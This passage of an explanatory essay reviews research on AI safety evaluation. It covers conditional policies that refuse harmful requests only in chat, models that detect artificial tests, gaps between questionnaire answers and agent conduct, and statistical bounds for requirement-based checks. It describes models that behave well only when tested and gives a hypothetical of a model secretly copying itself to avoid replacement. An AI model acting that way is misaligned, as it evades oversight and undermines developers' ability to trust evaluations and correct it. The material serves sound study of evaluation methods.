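In the experiments so far, nobody knows what rule the model learned. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case where the rules are known. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, answering multiple-choice questions. The same questions appeared under two labels, A and B. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, while Bob does the reverse. The trained model wrote as each character about half the time and answered 40% of questions correctly under each label.

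They then rewarded the model for correct answers under label A only. Its accuracy rose to 63% under A and fell to zero under B, because it now almost always wrote as Alice. Training under B alone made it write as Bob. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model still had the ability to answer them.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, in which the trained system is a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

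π = Σ_i w_i π_i.

Training changes only the weights w_i. The paper proves that every policy with less than the highest training reward eventually loses all its weight. If several policies tie for the highest reward, one that starts with more weight than another increases its lead over the other.

Ties make chat training risky. In an invented example, a model starts with the weights in the table, and chat training gives 1 point for refusing a harmful request and 0 for helping with it. The last column shows the weights after applying the equations until the policy that never refuses has almost disappeared.

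| Policy | Weight before training | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses harmful requests | 30% | 21% |
| Refuses only in chat | 50% | 78% |
| Never refuses | 20% | 1% |

Refusals rise from 80% to 99% in chat but fall from 30% to 21% with tools. Chat data cannot distinguish the first two policies. The same problem arises with any rule that is safe only while some condition holds, but here training also favors the worse of the two policies.

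Repeated retraining may not solve the problem. In another version, Barzdukas and colleagues labeled the questions by year and trained the model on 2025 and then on 2026. Each round improved the model's accuracy for the year it was trained on, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

The demonstration is relevant to every selection node whose variable the model can detect. It does not show how often ordinary training produces conditional policies, because Barzdukas and colleagues built them in deliberately. In real training, the policies can also change, which the equations do not allow for.

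### Signs of being tested

A developer can add tools to a test but can't easily remove every sign that it is a test. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass them whatever their format or tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs in which software silently logged forbidden calls with runs that had no such software. The share of runs without a forbidden call differed by at most 2.7 points for any model, which was not significant. But the models could not detect the logging, and both groups of runs used the same mock tools and artificial scenarios, so any signs of testing were equally present in both.

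A more informative experiment would vary the signs that a run is a test, such as by replacing invented records with ones from real work, but the developer still wouldn't know which signs the model responds to. The bounds on an agent's behavior are too wide to predict what it will do in deployment unless it mistakes most of the test runs for real use. Hidden recordings of real use would avoid this problem, but they reveal a harmful action only after it has happened.

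### Asking a model what it would do

Some safety tests only describe a situation and ask the model to judge it or choose what to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers do not establish how an agent would act. Inferring an agent's conduct from them requires assuming that the same model would act in line with its answers inside a scaffold, and that its conduct in one real situation would carry over to another.

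They concentrate on the step from answers to agents, and describe four differences:

- **Inputs:** a questionnaire states the relevant facts briefly, while an agent has to find them among a great deal of other material.
- **Outputs:** a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options, while an agent builds its own sequence of actions.
- **Interaction:** an agent receives feedback and adapts over many steps.
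- **Processing:** the scaffold adds memory and prompts the model to plan.

In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that a company will replace it tomorrow, and has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself. The corresponding agent sees chat about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email about a software update, and nobody points out that there is a decision to make.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Much of their evidence is about ability, such as a scaffold that raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that scaffolds change behavior, but not that they change which harms a model avoids. They also argue that training in chat is unlikely to align agents, for the same reasons. The success of the advice conversations counts against that as a general rule, although each case still needs testing.

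### Alignment through generalization

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes judging a model by requirements that its developers did not use in training. Each requirement specifies a distribution of situations, a way to score failures and a maximum acceptable score. For example, one might require that an agent with access to email take a forbidden action in no more than 5% of runs when someone asks for private records. Others would cover different tools and kinds of harm.

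To check a finished model, the evaluator draws n requirements at random from the whole population of requirements and tests each in k fresh situations. The model passes only if its average score is acceptable on every requirement. Suppose it actually misses more than a share ε of the population by a margin greater than γ. The chance that it passes anyway is at most δ if

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²).

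With ε and δ at 5% and γ at 10 percentage points, this means testing 120 requirements with 35 runs each, or 4,200 runs in total. To pass on the email requirement, the model could take a forbidden action in at most one of its 35 runs. The check is strict enough that a model with a true violation rate of exactly 5% on every requirement would almost certainly fail it.

The guarantee holds only if the draws are independent, the model stays fixed, and the population of requirements represents what people want. If developers change the model in response to the results, they need new draws. The population can include many formats and tools, so the method can account for those selection nodes, but it doesn't account for signs of being tested, because every draw is a test.

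Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method that gives more weight to requirements the model fails and combines the models from successive rounds. With high probability, the combination meets every training requirement if some single model can meet them all by a margin and each round finds a nearly optimal model for its weighting. They leave open when success on the training requirements extends to new ones.

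### Where the causal formalism strains

"Apparent intent" is a guess about what a model computes, whereas patients and trolleys exist independently of any diagram. Gupta and colleagues looked for something like it in the models' internal activity and found a pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. When the models had tools, the pattern was weaker in four of the five, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the others, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

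A selection diagram requires the pattern to be the same variable in both environments, but it may not be. When Gupta and colleagues derived the pattern again from prompts with tools, the result was only weakly similar to the original, with a similarity of 0.21 in Llama and 0.39 in Command R, where 1 means identical.

Nobody can read the learned rule from the weights either, so researchers infer it from behavior. Nawal and colleagues replaced parts of harmful requests with neutral wording. Replacing the requested operation, such as explaining how to produce a drug, changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points, while replacing the topic changed it by 8. But the new wording also changed how natural and practical the requests were, so the experiment doesn't show which of these properties the models respond to.

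### What an evaluator could report now

These claims use invented figures. Each is possible with current methods, provided that its assumptions hold.

| Claim | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| In chat, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests of these kinds. | The sample resembles what users ask, and the scoring recognizes refusals. |
| Turning tools on adds 10 points to the rate of forbidden actions. | The wording and the definition of harm stay the same, and the test tools behave like real ones. |
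| Refusal training in chat halved forbidden actions with tools. | The comparison model differs only in that training, and harmless tool use did not fall. |
| The model passed a check that a model missing more than 5% of requirements by over 10 points would pass at most one time in 20. | The draws were independent, the model was fixed beforehand, and the requirements represent the intended use. |
| Removing these signs of testing changed the rate of forbidden actions by less than 3 points. | To extend this to real use, the model must respond to no other signs of testing. |
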